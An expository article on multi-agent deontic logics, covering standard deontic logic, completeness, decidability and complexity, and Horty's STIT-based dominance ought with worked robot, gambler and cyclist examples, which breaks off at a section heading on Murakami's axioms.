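# Axiomatization and decidability of multi-agent deontic logics, and why decidability matters for machine ethics

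## Obligation as a logic: axioms, completeness and decidability

Deontic logic studies which statements about obligation, permission and prohibition follow from which others. The modern subject dates from 1951, when Georg Henrik von Wright modelled it on the logic of necessity and possibility. It is relevant to law, the rules of organisations and computer security. A multi-agent deontic logic is a formal language whose formulas express what each of several agents ought to do, may do and does.

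Part of the interest in such logics comes from robotics. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that their human overseers had chosen. They demonstrated this with a multi-agent logic due to John Horty, which, they noted, Murakami had axiomatized in 2004 and shown to be decidable. An axiomatization is a list of axioms and rules of inference from which the theorems of a logic follow, and a robot can use it to construct proofs. A logic is decidable if some algorithm always halts and answers correctly whether a given formula is valid. A logic can have an axiomatization without being decidable, in which case a robot may search for a proof forever.

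### Worlds, models and validity

The usual starting point is standard deontic logic (SDL), which is the most cited and studied system in the field according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). Its formulas combine letters p, q, r, which stand for statements, with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and one new operator, O. Op reads "it ought to be that p". Pp, "it is permissible that p", abbreviates ¬O¬p, and p is forbidden when O¬p holds.

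To fix when such formulas are true, logicians use models made of possible worlds. A model of SDL contains a set of worlds, a relation that links each world w to the worlds acceptable from w (those where everything obligatory at w is the case), and an assignment that makes each letter true or false at each world. The relation must be *serial*: from every world, at least one world is acceptable. The connectives behave as usual inside each world, and the two deontic operators look across the relation:

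- Op is true at w if p is true at every world acceptable from w.
- Pp is true at w if p is true at some world acceptable from w.

A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model, and satisfiable if it is true at some world of some model. So a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

The formula Op → p, "whatever ought to be is the case", should not be valid, because people break obligations. A model with two worlds, w and v, refutes it. Let v be the only world acceptable from w and also the only world acceptable from v, and let p be true at v and false at w. Then Op is true at w, but p is false there. Such a model is called a counter-model, and much of what follows depends on whether an algorithm can find one.

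### The axioms of standard deontic logic

SDL has three groups of axioms and two rules. The letters can stand for any formula, so each line below is a schema with infinitely many instances.

- **Tautologies:** every formula that is true by its connectives alone, such as p ∨ ¬p.
- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its antecedent is too, so is its consequent.
- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.
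- **Modus ponens:** from p and p → q, infer q.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, so is Op.

Necessitation applies only to formulas provable from the axioms, so it does not allow a step from "p is true" to "p is obligatory". It still makes every logical truth obligatory, which few people believe about real duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a convenience that keeps SDL within the well-studied family of *normal* modal logics, those that contain K and necessitation.

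Here is a small theorem with its complete proof.

1. p → (p ∨ q), a tautology.
2. O(p → (p ∨ q)), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. O(p → (p ∨ q)) → (Op → O(p ∨ q)), an instance of K.
4. Op → O(p ∨ q), from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens.

A program can check each of these four lines by comparing strings of symbols, without making any judgement about duties. The theorem itself may be unwelcome, since reading p as "the letter is mailed" and q as "the letter is burned" gives Ross's paradox. The same steps, with K used twice, turn the tautology p → (q → (p ∧ q)) into the theorem that if p and q are each obligatory, then p ∧ q is obligatory too.

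### Soundness and completeness

We have described SDL through models and through proofs, but have not yet shown that the two descriptions match. They match if the axiomatization is sound, meaning that every theorem is valid, and complete, meaning that every valid formula is a theorem.

Soundness is usually easier to prove than completeness. One checks that each axiom is valid and that the rules preserve validity. To check D, suppose Op is true at w. By seriality, some world v is acceptable from w, and p is true at v. If O¬p were also true at w, ¬p would be true at v, which is impossible. So ¬O¬p is true at w.

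Completeness takes more work to prove because, for any formula that cannot be derived from the axioms, the proof must construct a model where it fails. SDL is both sound and complete for the models with a serial relation (McNamara 2010, *Supplement to Deontic Logic*).

Without D, the system would still be sound but would no longer be complete. The remaining axioms hold even in a model that violates seriality, such as one with a single world from which no world is acceptable. Op and O¬p are both true in that model because there is no acceptable world where either p or ¬p could fail. D is therefore false there, so it cannot be proved from the remaining axioms. Adding Op → p to the full system would keep it complete but make it unsound, because Op → p is false in the two-world counter-model above.

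A subtler case is O(Op → p), "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled", which is not a theorem of SDL even though it sounds like it should be. For a counter-model, let the only world acceptable from w be v, the only one acceptable from v be u, and the only one acceptable from u be u itself, with p true at u alone. At v, Op is true and p is false, so Op → p is false at v and O(Op → p) is false at w. One can add the formula as an axiom, but then the models must meet a new condition, that every world acceptable from some world is also acceptable from itself. Work on axiomatization generally proceeds this way, by finding the condition on models that matches a new axiom, or the axiom that matches a new condition, and proving the match with a completeness theorem.

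A logic is *finitely axiomatizable* if all its theorems can be derived from finitely many schemas and the standard rules. SDL is an example, since its theorems follow from K, D and a few schemas for the tautologies. Some logics, including one discussed below, need a separate schema for each of infinitely many numbers.

### Two lists

Propositional logic, the part of the language without O, is decidable. A formula with k letters has a truth table of 2ᵏ rows, and an algorithm can check every row for one where the formula is false. First-order logic, which adds "for all x" and "there is an x", is only semi-decidable. Some algorithm halts with "yes" on every valid formula but may run forever on the others. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can halt with the correct answer on every formula.

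A logic is decidable if one program can list all its theorems and another can list all its non-theorems. To decide a formula, we alternate between the programs, running one step of each at a time, until the formula appears in one of the lists. Every formula is either a theorem or a non-theorem, so it must appear after finitely many steps. We don't need to estimate in advance how long this will take.

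A complete finite axiomatization guarantees only that a program can list the theorems. The program generates every finite string of symbols in order of length, checks whether each one is a correct proof, and prints the last line of each correct proof. Completeness ensures that every valid formula eventually appears. But if a formula has not appeared after a billion steps, it may still be a theorem whose shortest proof is longer than any string tried so far, so its absence never shows that it is a non-theorem. First-order logic, for example, has a complete axiomatization, but no program can list its non-theorems.

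For modal logics, the list of non-theorems usually comes from finite models. A logic has the *finite model property* if every formula that fails in some model of the logic fails in a finite one. The textbook chapter *Computability and Complexity* uses the two-lists argument to prove that a finitely axiomatizable normal modal logic with this property is decidable. A program can generate all finite structures of worlds, but it must print only formulas that fail in models of the logic, so it first tests each structure against the axioms. This test always finishes because there are finitely many axioms and, in a finite structure, only finitely many ways to make an axiom's letters true or false at the worlds. If the structure passes, the program evaluates formulas in it and prints the ones that fail.

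Neither ingredient is enough for decidability alone. The same chapter describes a logic that has the finite model property but is undecidable. The construction starts with a set of numbers that a program can list but no program can decide, such as the code numbers of all computer programs that eventually halt. Each number is assigned a formula, and the logic's axioms are a few fixed ones plus the formulas for the numbers in the set. A number's formula is a theorem exactly when the number is in the set, so an algorithm that decided which formulas are theorems would also decide the set. Because there are infinitely many axioms to check, no program can reliably identify the logic's finite models and use them to list the non-theorems.

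Bringsjord and colleagues described provability similarly, with a proof confirming that a formula is provable and a counter-model confirming that it is not. This is a working procedure for a decidable logic with finite counter-models, but it is too optimistic for logics in general, because the only counter-models may be infinite and there may be no method for finding them.

For SDL both lists exist, and the search for a countermodel is bounded. If a formula fails in a model, merging the worlds that agree on all its subformulas leaves it false and produces at most 2ⁿ worlds for a formula of length n. This technique is called *filtration*. It also keeps the relation serial, since every world that had an acceptable world before the merger still has one. An algorithm can therefore check the formula in every serial model with up to 2ⁿ worlds and then stop, without listing any theorems.

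### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

"The robot checks the formula" can describe three different computations, and a result about one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

"Decidable" refers to the task of *deciding validity*, which means determining whether a formula is true in all models. This task also covers reasoning from a code of rules, as a robot would do. Rules A and B, taken as true in the current situation, entail that C is permissible exactly when (A ∧ B) → PC is valid. Marx notes in *Complexity of Modal Logic* that consequence from finitely many premises in this sense reduces to validity.

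*Model checking* means evaluating a formula at one world of a given finite model. An algorithm can do this for SDL by marking the worlds where each subformula is true, working from the smallest subformulas to the largest. The result applies only to that model. For example, Op → Oq is true in a model where p and q are true at every world, but it is not valid and would be a poor principle to build into a machine.

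*Proof checking* means confirming that each line of a finished proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. This is feasible even for first-order logic, where validity is undecidable, because the proof has already been found. A robot that receives its proofs from outside needs only a checker, but one that must find them itself, or establish that none exists, faces the validity problem.

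### How long a decision takes

Decidability puts no limit on time, so a procedure that establishes it can be too slow to use, as the bound for SDL shows. The formula ¬Op has three subformulas (itself, Op and p), so filtration leaves at most 2³ = 8 worlds. Eight worlds form 64 ordered pairs, which give 2⁶⁴ possible relations, or about 18 quintillion. Only a small fraction of these are not serial, so deciding SDL by trying all the rest is impractical.

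Computational complexity theory classifies decidable problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs as the length n of the input grows. The classes that come up in deontic logic are these:

- **PTIME:** time bounded by a polynomial such as n² or n³.
- **NP** (nondeterministic polynomial time): every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability in propositional logic belongs here, with a row of the truth table as certificate.
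- **PSPACE:** memory bounded by a polynomial. The time may be exponential.
- **EXPTIME:** time bounded by an exponential such as 2ⁿ.
- **NEXPTIME** (nondeterministic exponential time): like NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it may be exponential.
- **2-EXPTIME:** time bounded by a double exponential such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Problems that are hard for EXPTIME or any larger class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe the same is true of problems that are hard for NP or PSPACE, but no one has proved it.

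At a billion steps per second, the running times compare as follows.

| Input length n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | 2^(2ⁿ) steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 nanoseconds | 32 nanoseconds | 4.3 seconds |
| 6 | 36 nanoseconds | 64 nanoseconds | about 585 years |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1.1 seconds | beyond any physical scale |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | about 37 years | beyond any physical scale |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | about 40 trillion years | beyond any physical scale |

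If an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of n symbols, a computer a thousand times faster can handle inputs only about ten symbols longer in the same time. But these are worst-case figures, and a formula written for a practical purpose may be far easier than the worst formula of its length.

The tasks differ in difficulty here too. For basic modal logic, which is SDL without D or the seriality requirement, *Modal logic decidability* (Potikas, 2017) gives linear time for model checking and PSPACE-completeness for validity. *Computability and Complexity* presents Ladner's theorem that every normal modal logic between the basic one and the stronger system S4 is PSPACE-hard. SDL lies in that range, so it is no easier than basic modal logic. Extra axioms can also make a logic easier to decide. Satisfiability is only NP-complete in S5, the logic of necessity where the worlds fall into groups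 and each world is linked to all the worlds in its own group.

Papers on deontic logic often state their complexity bounds for satisfiability. A procedure that decides satisfiability also decides validity, since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. But the two problems may differ in complexity, because a short certificate that a model exists does not turn into a short certificate that none exists.

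### No agents and no actions

SDL is thus finitely axiomatized, sound, complete and decidable, but it is still the wrong logic for a robot. Bringsjord and colleagues explained when presenting it that SDL represents neither agents nor the actions they might perform. Let p be "the patient has received the medicine" and suppose that two robots work on the ward. Op is true, but this does not determine which robot ought to act, or whether either of them did wrong if the patient went without.

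Logics of agency have an operator [i], read "agent i sees to it that", for which [i]p → p is a principle of the logic. If a single letter r stood for "robot 1 gives the medicine" instead, r → p would not be a theorem, because r and p would be logically unrelated. Somebody would have to add that link as a premise, and do the same for every action of every robot.

The operator also separates duties that ordinary language often does not distinguish. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane ought not to light a candle. If i is Jane and p is "the candle is lit", this is O¬[i]p, and Jane complies by leaving the candle alone, even if somebody else lights it. The formula O[i]¬p, which is stronger on most accounts, requires Jane to see to it that the candle stays unlit, for instance by locking it in a box. The difference matters for a robot that shares a room with other robots,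 since the two duties require different behaviour.

Even these formulas start with the impersonal "it ought to be that" and put the agent after it. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted an operator that attaches the obligation directly to the agent, O_i for "agent i ought to see to it that". They insisted that O_i p does not mean the same as O[i]p.

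## What each of several agents ought to do

The philosopher John Horty defined the operator O_i in *Agency and obligation* (1996), building on a logic of action by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff, and developed it at length in his book *Agency and deontic logic* (2001). Logics in this family are called STIT logics, after "seeing to it that". Their models contain more than those of SDL because they have to represent what each agent can choose and how good the possible results are.

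### Moments, histories and choices

A STIT model represents time as a tree whose points are *moments*. Each moment has one past but may have several possible futures. A *history* is a complete path through the tree, representing one full course that events could take. H_m is the set of histories that pass through moment m.

"The patient will recover" may be true on some histories through a moment m and false on others, so it has no truth value at m alone. STIT logic therefore evaluates formulas at a moment and a history, written m/h.

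For each agent, the model divides H_m into non-overlapping *choice cells*. Each cell is one choice available to the agent at m, and it contains the histories that choice leaves open. Which of these histories comes about depends on the other agents and on chance. Two histories that share a moment later than m always lie in the same cell, since nothing the agent does at m can separate them.

The truth conditions, as given in EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of slides from the European Agent Systems Summer School, are these:

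- □A is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in H_m. A is then *settled*.
- ◇A is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for some history h′ in H_m.
- [i]A is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the same choice cell of agent i as h.

Suppose a robot gives a patient a medicine that cures some patients and not others. On a history where the patient recovers, "the robot sees to it that the patient receives the medicine" is true, but "the robot sees to it that the patient recovers" is false, because the robot's cell also contains a history where the patient does not recover.

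The clause for [i] has the odd consequence that if it is settled that it will rain, every agent sees to it that it rains. Ruhr University Bochum's lecture notes, *Session 9*, present a stricter operator that avoids this, the *deliberative* stit, defined as [i]A ∧ ◇¬A, which also requires that A could have been false. The dominance ought defined below still uses the plain [i] because, according to *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), it gives a simpler logic.

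With several agents, the model must also satisfy *independence of agents*, which requires that if we pick one available choice cell for each agent, in any combination, at least one history lies in all of them. So no agent's choice can make another agent's choice impossible. In an example from the Ruhr notes, if Tim can see to it that he dances with Tom, then Tom cannot at the same moment have the choice of not dancing with Tim. A model that meets the condition would give Tim the choice of asking and Tom the choice of accepting, with the dance as a joint result. In general, no agent can have the power to guarantee p while another has the power to guarantee ¬p, since p would be both true and false on a history where both used their power.

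### Why "it ought to be that i does A" is too strong

Horty's models add a real number for each history, with higher numbers for better histories. These values define an impersonal ought much like the O of SDL. When there are finitely many histories, OA is true at m/h if A is true on all the best histories in H_m. In general, including cases without a best history, OA is true at m/h if A is true on some history in H_m and on every history in H_m at least as valuable as it.

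Roderick Chisholm proposed in 1964 that "S ought to bring it about that p" means "it ought to be that S brings it about that p". We could then write an agent's duty as O[i]A, without a new operator.

The formula O[i]A gives the right result in an example of Horty's where one might expect it to fail. Karen has $10,000 and wants a horse priced at $15,000. She can offer her $10,000, which the owner may accept or refuse, or she can throw the money away. In the best history the owner accepts, leaving Karen $10,000 poorer. So it ought to be that she is $10,000 poorer, and she can ensure this by throwing her money away. But if i is Karen and A stands for "Karen is $10,000 poorer", O[i]A is false, as it should be, because in the best history she chooses to make the offer, and the offer does not guarantee that she parts with the money.

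The proposal fails for a gambler who has $5 and can either keep it or bet it, double or nothing, on a coin toss. The value of each history is the money the gambler has at the end.

| Choice | History | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | wins | 10 |
| Gamble | loses | 0 |
| Refrain | keeps the stake | 5 |

Let A be "the agent gambles". In the best history, which is worth 10, the agent gambles, and A is true throughout the cell for gambling, so O[i]A is true. Yet few people would conclude that the agent ought to gamble. Bartha (2002), in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, adds that the result is doubly strange because it does not depend on the odds. The model contains no probabilities, so O[i]A would still be true if the chance of winning were one in a million.

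The proposal can also miss obligations. Suppose refraining is worth 10, the same as winning the bet. Gambling can then do no better than refraining and may do worse, so the agent ought to refrain. But O[i]¬A is false, because the best histories include one where the agent gambles and one where it refrains.

The problem with both versions is that O[i]A depends only on the best histories, whereas an agent chooses a whole cell, including any histories in it that are not among the best.

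### The dominance ought

Horty's solution is to compare choices as decision theory compares options under uncertainty. Under the simplest comparison, one choice is preferred to another if every one of its outcomes is at least as good as every outcome of the other. This works for the gambler but is too demanding when several agents act, because an agent's worst outcome may be due entirely to somebody else. Horty therefore compares choices separately for each way the other agents might act, using a definition with five parts.

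1. **States.** A *state* for agent i at m is the set of histories left open once every other agent has picked a cell. With two agents, the states for one are simply the choice cells of the other. An agent acting alone faces a single state, which is H_m.
2. **Preference.** For sets of histories X and Y, X ≤ Y if no history in X has a higher value than any history in Y.
3. **Weak dominance.** For choices K and K′ of agent i, K′ weakly dominates K, written K ⪯ K′, if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S.
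4. **Strict dominance.** K′ strictly dominates K, written K ≺ K′, if K ⪯ K′ holds and K′ ⪯ K does not.
5. **Optimal choices.** K is *optimal* if no available choice strictly dominates it.

If agent i has finitely many choices, O_i A is true at m/h when A is true on every history in every optimal cell. Independence of agents ensures that K ∩ S always contains a history. Without it, K ∩ S could be empty, and some comparisons would hold vacuously.

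The gambler acts alone, so there is only one state. Gambling leads to 10 or 0 and refraining leads to 5, so neither choice dominates the other and both are optimal. The gambler therefore has no obligation to gamble or to refrain. If refraining leads to 10 instead, it strictly dominates gambling, and the gambler ought to refrain.

Suppose that the two robots on the hospital ward each carry a different medicine for the same patient. Each can give its medicine or withhold it, which makes four histories. If the medicines work well together, the values might be as follows.

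| | Robot 2 gives | Robot 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 gives** | 10 | 4 |
| **Robot 1 withholds** | 7 | 0 |

Comparing every outcome of giving with every outcome of withholding does not settle what robot 1 ought to do, because giving its medicine can lead to a value of 4 and withholding it to a value of 7. Dominance settles the question by comparing robot 1's options separately for each choice robot 2 might make. If robot 2 gives, robot 1 achieves 10 by giving and 7 by withholding. If robot 2 withholds, the values are 4 and 0. Giving is better in both states, so it is robot 1's only optimal choice. With g₁ for "robot 1 gives its medicine" and g₂ for "robot 2 gives its medicine", O_1 g₁ is true. Comparing the columns in the same way (10 against 4, and 7 against 0) shows that O_2 g₂ is also true. Robot 1 has no obligation to see to it that the patient gets both medicines, because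 that is not in its power.

Next suppose that the medicines are dangerous in combination. Only one number changes.

| | Robot 2 gives | Robot 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 gives** | 1 | 4 |
| **Robot 1 withholds** | 7 | 0 |

Robot 1 does better to withhold if robot 2 gives (7 against 1) and to give if robot 2 withholds (4 against 0). Neither choice dominates, so both are optimal, and robot 1 ought to see to only what both choices guarantee, which here is nothing beyond what is already settled. The same holds for robot 2, which does better to withhold if robot 1 gives (4 against 1) and to give if robot 1 withholds (7 against 0). By contrast, the impersonal ought requires robot 2 to give and robot 1 to withhold, as they do on the best history, so O[2]g₂ and O[1]¬g₁ are both true.

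If neither robot acts, the patient gets nothing, and neither robot has violated an obligation. This result is defensible, because neither robot knows what the other will do and each could cause harm by acting. But a hospital would want to prevent it, so the robots' designers would need to add something that the values do not provide, such as a rule about which robot goes first. Another option is to consider what the two robots ought to do as a group, which has drawbacks that a later section describes.

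An agent with more than one optimal choice can still have obligations. In *Session 10* (2019), lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum, Rick and Morty are organising a party to which both A and B should come.

| | Morty invites A | Morty invites B | Morty does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rick invites A** | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| **Rick invites B** | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| **Rick does nothing** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

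For Rick, inviting A and inviting B each strictly dominate doing nothing, and neither dominates the other. So he ought to see to it that he invites A or B, but he is not obligated to invite A in particular, or B in particular. The same is true of Morty.

### Infinitely many choices

The clause about optimal cells can fail if an agent has infinitely many choices. Suppose an agent can name any whole number and the outcome is worth the number named. Every choice is strictly dominated by the choice of a larger number, so no choice is optimal. Then "A is true in every optimal cell" holds trivially for every A, so the agent has contradictory obligations.

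Horty's final definition avoids this. O_i A is true at m/h if, for every choice K of agent i that does not guarantee A, there is a choice K′ such that

- K′ strictly dominates K,
- K′ guarantees A, and
- every choice that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees A.

In the example, the agent ought to name a number above 100, because 101 strictly dominates every choice of 100 or less, and every choice at least as good as 101 is also above 100. The agent has no obligation to name a number of 100 or less. With finitely many choices, this definition agrees with the simpler one.

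### What the values leave out

Dominance ignores how likely the outcomes are, which can mislead a modeller. In an example from the Ruhr notes, a student can study or slack. Studying is worth 4 if the student passes and 0 if not, while slacking is worth 6 and 2. Slacking dominates because it is worth more whether or not the student passes, but studying makes a pass more likely. If the chance of passing is 80 per cent with study and 10 per cent without, studying has the higher expected value, at 3.2 compared with 2.4 for slacking.

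The argument for slacking fails under Horty's definition. Passing and failing are not choices of another agent, so they are not states, and neither of the student's choices dominates the other. But if a modeller adds an examiner as a second agent who chooses between "pass" and "fail", the definition implies that the student ought to slack. Independence of agents does not prevent this, because it requires only that every combination of choices be possible, not that the examiner be equally likely to pass the student whatever the student does.

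Bartha's main objection is that each history has the same value for all agents, which he thinks is justified only within utilitarian ethics. In the gambling example, winning is better than refraining only from the gambler's point of view. If the bookmaker's money counts equally, one side's gain is the other's loss and all outcomes are equally good. Bartha notes that the example can be repaired, for instance by replacing the bet with research that could bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. He proposes letting the evaluation of histories vary from agent to agent, which would also allow for conflicts between individual and collective welfare.

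### Models without values

When choices are finite, the truth condition for O_i uses the values only to pick out the optimal cells, so we can leave the values out and mark those cells directly. Lyon and van Berkel (2024) use models of this kind in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, as Lyon did in his doctoral thesis, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021).

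These *relational models* also leave out time. The operators □, [i] and O_i only ever compare histories through the same moment, so a single moment is enough. A model has a non-empty set W of worlds, which play the part of the histories through that moment, and for each agent i a division of W into choice cells and a set I_i of worlds acceptable for i. The models meet these conditions:

- **C1:** For each agent, being in the same choice cell is an equivalence relation, so every world lies in exactly one of the agent's cells.
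- **C2:** If we pick one cell for each agent, at least one world lies in all of them. This is independence of agents.
- **C3:** Each agent has at most k choices. Formally, among any k + 1 worlds, at least two lie in the same cell. The condition is optional, and k = 0 means that there is no limit.
- **D1:** I_i is a subset of W, so acceptable worlds are always possible ones.
- **D2:** I_i is not empty.
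- **D3:** If a world is in I_i, so is every other world in the same choice cell of agent i.

By D2 and D3, the acceptable worlds for an agent form one or more whole choice cells, and these replace the optimal choices. The truth conditions are now short:

- □p is true at w if p is true at every world in W.
- [i]p is true at w if p is true at every world in agent i's cell around w.
- O_i p is true at w if p is true at every world in I_i.
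- P_i p is true at w if p is true at some world in I_i.

Since the last two conditions do not depend on w, an agent has the same obligations at every world of a model, including worlds where it violates them.

D3 makes O_i an ought about action. It ensures that O_i p and O_i[i]p are equivalent, because if p is true throughout I_i, it is true throughout every cell inside I_i. Without D3, a cell could contain both acceptable and unacceptable worlds, so O_i p might be true even though no choice of the agent guarantees p. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) starts from a more minimal class of models, uses the combination O_i[i]p for "agent i ought to see to it that p", and notes that how this combination behaves depends on which models one adopts.

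The conditions also exclude conflicts of duty. D2 rules out having both O_i p and O_i ¬p. C2, D2 and D3 rule out having both O_1 p and O_2 ¬p, because some world is acceptable for both agents, and p would have to be both true and false there. So all the agents can always fulfil their obligations together. Anyone who believes that real duties sometimes conflict will find this too strong, but models with values have the same feature.

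### Why both kinds of model give the same logic

*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) proves that models with values and relational models validate the same formulas. The proof is for a larger language that can also express past and future, but the idea is easiest to see at a single moment.

Suppose that a formula fails in some relational model. We keep its worlds and choice cells and replace the sets I_i with values. Van Berkel and Lyon show that every formula keeps its truth value if the values meet three criteria:

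1. Within any state for agent i, worlds outside I_i have values no higher than those of worlds inside I_i.
2. Worlds that are acceptable for every agent have higher values than all other worlds.
3. Within any state for agent i, all worlds in I_i have the same value.

A simple assignment that works gives the value 1 to worlds acceptable for every agent and 0 to all others. Suppose an agent chooses between an acceptable cell and an unacceptable one. If all the other agents do their duty, the acceptable cell yields 1 and the unacceptable one 0; otherwise both yield 0. The acceptable cell therefore strictly dominates. Two acceptable cells yield the same value in every state, so neither strictly dominates the other. The optimal cells are therefore exactly the ones inside I_i. This means O_i p is true in the new model exactly when it was true in the old one, so the formula that failed in the old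 model also fails in the new one.

Going from values to a relational model is easy when each agent has finitely many choices. We let I_i be the set of worlds in agent i's optimal cells. D2 holds because at least one cell is optimal, and D3 holds because I_i is a union of whole cells. With infinitely many choices there may be no optimal cell, as with the agent who names a number, and then I_i would be empty. Van Berkel and Lyon avoid this problem by using an axiomatization. Every formula valid in the relational models is a theorem, by completeness, and every theorem is valid in the models with values, by soundness.

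An algorithm that decides validity for Horty's logic can therefore ignore numbers altogether and look for counter-models among the relational models.

### Two cyclists

Lyon and van Berkel illustrate the relational models with Jade and Kai, who are cycling towards each other on a two-lane road in Britain. Each can keep left or right, and they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. The law requires each to keep left, whatever the other does.

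| World | Jade | Kai | Collision? | Acceptable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | left | left | no | Jade and Kai |
| w2 | right | left | yes | Kai |
| w3 | left | right | yes | Jade |
| w4 | right | right | no | neither |

Jade's choice cells are {w1, w3} for left and {w2, w4} for right. Kai's are {w1, w2} for left and {w3, w4} for right. Each of Jade's cells shares exactly one world with each of Kai's, so C2 holds, and C3 holds for k = 2. The acceptable sets are I_j = {w1, w3} for Jade and I_k = {w1, w2} for Kai. Each is a single whole cell, so D1 to D3 hold.

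"Jade keeps left" is true at both worlds in I_j, so Jade ought to see to it that she keeps left, and Kai has the corresponding duty. But Jade has no obligation to see to it that there is no collision, because a collision happens at w3, which is acceptable for her, and she cannot prevent it alone. For the same reason, P_j coll is true, where coll stands for "there is a collision". This means only that Jade can do her duty and still be in a collision, although the formula literally reads "Jade is permitted to see to it that there is a collision". If both cyclists do their duty, the result is w1, where there is no collision.

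Avoiding collisions would not by itself produce these duties. If we give the value 1 to the two safe worlds and 0 to the others, keeping left is better for Jade when Kai keeps left and worse when he keeps right. Neither choice dominates, so neither cyclist has a duty to keep to either side. The construction above reproduces the law by giving 1 to w1 alone, so w4 has the value 0 even though it is safe. The equivalence of the two kinds of model guarantees that suitable values exist, but these values need not measure anything people care about.

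Lyon and van Berkel express a violated duty with the formula

O_j left_jade ∧ ◇left_jade ∧ [j]¬left_jade.

The formula means that Jade ought to keep left, that it is possible for her to be on the left, and that she sees to it that she is not. All three parts are true at w2. The first holds at every world, the second holds because she keeps left at w1, and the third holds because she keeps right throughout her cell {w2, w4}. The formula is true at w4 for the same reasons, so Jade violates her duty there too, although nobody is hurt. At w3 the cyclists collide, but the formula is false because Jade keeps left. The corresponding formula for Kai is true there.

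## Axioms, completeness and decidability by finite models

A robot needs axioms to derive duties in Horty's logic. An algorithm that decides validity also needs a limit on how large a counter-model can be. Finding the axioms and the limit is easier for a logic of choice alone, so we start there and add obligation afterwards.

### Choice without obligation

Ming Xu axiomatized the logic of □ and [i] in *Facing the Future* (2001), a book he wrote with Belnap and Perloff. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) restates his system in simpler notation. The system's rules are modus ponens and necessitation for □. Besides the tautologies, it has four groups of axioms for agents 1 to n. The formula ⟨i⟩p abbreviates ¬[i]¬p and means that p is true somewhere in agent i's current cell.

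- **S5 for □:** □(p → q) → (□p → □q), □p → p and ◇p → □◇p. Whatever is settled is true, and whatever is possible is settled to be possible.
- **S5 for each [i]:** the same three schemas with [i] in place of □ and ⟨i⟩ in place of ◇. Whatever an agent sees to is true, and all worlds in a cell agree on what the agent sees to there.
- **From □ to [i]:** □p → [i]p. Every agent sees to whatever is settled.
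- **Independence:** (◇[1]p₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]pₙ) → ◇([1]p₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]pₙ). If each agent has a choice that guarantees something, all of them can make those choices together.

Independence is valid because of condition C2. If we pick, for each agent i, a cell where pᵢ is true throughout, some world lies in all these cells, and every [i]pᵢ is true there. A language with infinitely many agents needs a separate independence schema for each number of agents.

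The previous section used models to show that one agent cannot have the power to guarantee p while another has the power to guarantee ¬p. We can also prove this from the axioms. By the independence axiom, ◇[1]p ∧ ◇[2]¬p implies ◇([1]p ∧ [2]¬p). Since whatever an agent sees to is true, this implies ◇(p ∧ ¬p), which is impossible.

Xu proved his axioms complete for models with moments and histories. *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* (Herzig and Schwarzentruber, 2008) shows that the relational models satisfy the same formulas. To turn a moment into a relational model, Herzig and Schwarzentruber use its histories as the worlds. To turn a relational model into a tree, they build a first moment followed by one later moment for each world, so each world corresponds to exactly one history.

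### A simpler axiom for independence

Balbiani and colleagues found a shorter schema that can replace independence. For two agents it is ◇p → ⟨2⟩⟨1⟩p. To see why this is valid, picture the worlds in a table with agent 1's choices as rows and agent 2's as columns. If p is true at some world in the table, we can reach that world in two moves, first within our current column to that world's row, then along the row. Independence ensures that the cell where the column and row cross is not empty.

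Xu's axiom for two agents follows from this schema in seven steps:

1. ◇[1]p → ⟨2⟩⟨1⟩[1]p, an instance of the new schema.
2. ◇[1]p → ⟨2⟩[1]p, since ⟨1⟩[1]p implies [1]p in S5.
3. (◇[1]p ∧ [2]q) → (⟨2⟩[1]p ∧ [2][2]q), since [2]q implies [2][2]q in S5.
4. (◇[1]p ∧ [2]q) → ⟨2⟩([1]p ∧ [2]q), by K for [2].
5. ◇(◇[1]p ∧ [2]q) → ◇⟨2⟩([1]p ∧ [2]q), by necessitation and K for □.
6. (◇[1]p ∧ ◇[2]q) → ◇⟨2⟩([1]p ∧ [2]q), by S5 for □.
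7. (◇[1]p ∧ ◇[2]q) → ◇([1]p ∧ [2]q), since ⟨2⟩ implies ◇.

With more agents, the schema becomes ◇p → ⟨k⟩⋀⟨i⟩p, where the conjunction ⋀ covers every agent i other than k.

Balbiani and colleagues point out that a logic with at least two agents does not need □ as a separate operator, because □p is equivalent to [2][1]p and ◇p is equivalent to ⟨2⟩⟨1⟩p. Agent 2 can therefore see to it that agent 1 sees to it that p only if p is already settled, so one robot cannot make another act at a single moment.

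### Murakami's axioms for the dominance ought

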